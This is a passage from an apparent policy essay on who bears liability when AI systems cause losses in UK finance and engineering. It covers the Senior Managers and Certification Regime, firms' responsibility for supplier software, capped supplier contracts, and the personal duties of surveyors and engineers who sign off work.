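where 0 marks the chances without the test and 1 the chances with it. Suppose a penalty would cost a senior manager £200,000. Without the test, the chance of a breach is 10% and the chance of a penalty after one is 50%. With the test, these fall to 2% and 5%. Insisting on the test is then worth £9,800 to the manager. The dealer can't order a test or slow the orders down, so nothing the dealer does alters *p* or *q*. With the same figures, the dealer bears an expected cost of £10,000 and has no way to reduce it, which makes the system no safer.

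On this reasoning, the SMCR is better in principle than the arrangements in Elish's cases, because its heaviest duty falls on people with the power to delay a launch, and it excuses them if they acted reasonably. It can still produce a crumple zone if a firm blames junior staff under the conduct rules to deflect attention from its senior managers, or if it makes a senior manager responsible for a supplier's AI without the budget to test it or the authority to drop it. In the AUIM case, the prospectus named a portfolio manager with almost no role in the fund, but the SEC settled with two more senior people. This suggests that a regulator can pursue people other than the one named in a document.

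Pay can also outweigh the incentive. If insisting on the test delays the launch and costs the manager a £20,000 bonus, a £9,800 saving won't change the decision. A firm that wants its managers to refuse unsafe systems should make sure they don't lose money by refusing.

Some evidence suggests that liability changes behaviour, though not only in the intended way. Addleshaw Goddard reports that the Treasury Committee appears to have heard that worries about personal liability may be holding back AI in some areas. Some respondents to the Treasury's consultation said that the regime deters foreign candidates from senior UK jobs. Neither finding shows whether managers are rejecting unsafe systems or just unfamiliar ones. Clearer guidance on reasonable steps would help them tell the difference, because a manager who knows which tests are enough has less reason to reject a system that has passed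 them.

### The signatory, the firm and the supplier

The firm carries most of the financial liability for a program's mistakes. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) summarises the FCA's position that firms cannot outsource responsibility to algorithms or technology vendors. The pension scheme can therefore claim its £280,000 from the firm without working out whether the supplier's code, the firm's settings or a dealer caused the loss.

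The firm may then try to recover the money from the supplier, but software contracts often cap what the supplier must pay. If the cap is one year's fee of £50,000, the firm bears at least £230,000 even if the fault was entirely in the supplier's code. The supplier's engineers could be the only people who understood the fault, but the SMCR doesn't normally cover them because they work outside the regulated firm. The Treasury Committee wanted the main AI and cloud providers brought under the UK's regime for critical third parties, which would let the regulators supervise them directly.

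| Who is liable | To whom | What the other side has to show | Usual consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior manager | FCA or PRA | A reasonable step the manager failed to take | Fine, censure or ban |
| Officer who authorised the program | FCA or PRA; employer | A careless or dishonest approval | Fine or ban; discipline at work |
| Investment firm | Client; FCA | A broken mandate that caused a loss; a broken rule | Compensation; fine |
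| Software supplier | The firm that bought the software | A broken supply contract | Compensation, often capped |
| Surveyor or engineer who signs | Client, sometimes others who relied on the work; professional body | Work below the standard of a competent professional; a broken professional rule | Compensation, usually from the employer or its insurer; loss of the right to practise |

People who sign for physical assets can be sued for compensation by those who relied on their work, which rarely happens to senior managers in finance. In *Merrett v Babb* (2001), a surveyor signed a mortgage valuation while working for a firm that later collapsed without insurance to cover the claim. The Court of Appeal held that he owed the home buyer a personal duty of care, even though she had never dealt with him. A surveyor who signs an AI-assisted valuation could be in the same position. If the program's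 summary of a lease missed a break clause, that would be a defence only if a competent surveyor would also have relied on the summary without reading the lease. A court would probably consult the RICS standard on that question.

Engineers may be answerable even for work they delegate sensibly. After the Hyatt Regency collapse, the Missouri court upheld discipline against both the project engineer, Daniel Duncan, and Jack Gillum, whose seal was on the structural drawings. Gillum had left Duncan to deal with the connection that failed, but his seal made him responsible for the engineering. By contrast, a senior manager who had chosen a competent deputy and checked the deputy's reports would have had a defence under the SMCR.

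The stricter rule suits a bridge or a dam, where one engineer can review the critical calculations before construction and the public can't check them afterwards. It would suit a trading program much less well, since no one person could review every order. It also fits badly with software that ranks thousands of water mains. An engineer can reasonably seal the design for one replacement main, but sealing the whole ranking would mean accepting personal liability for mains they have never looked at. The water company should carry that liability and ask the engineer to sign only for mains whose records they have checked.
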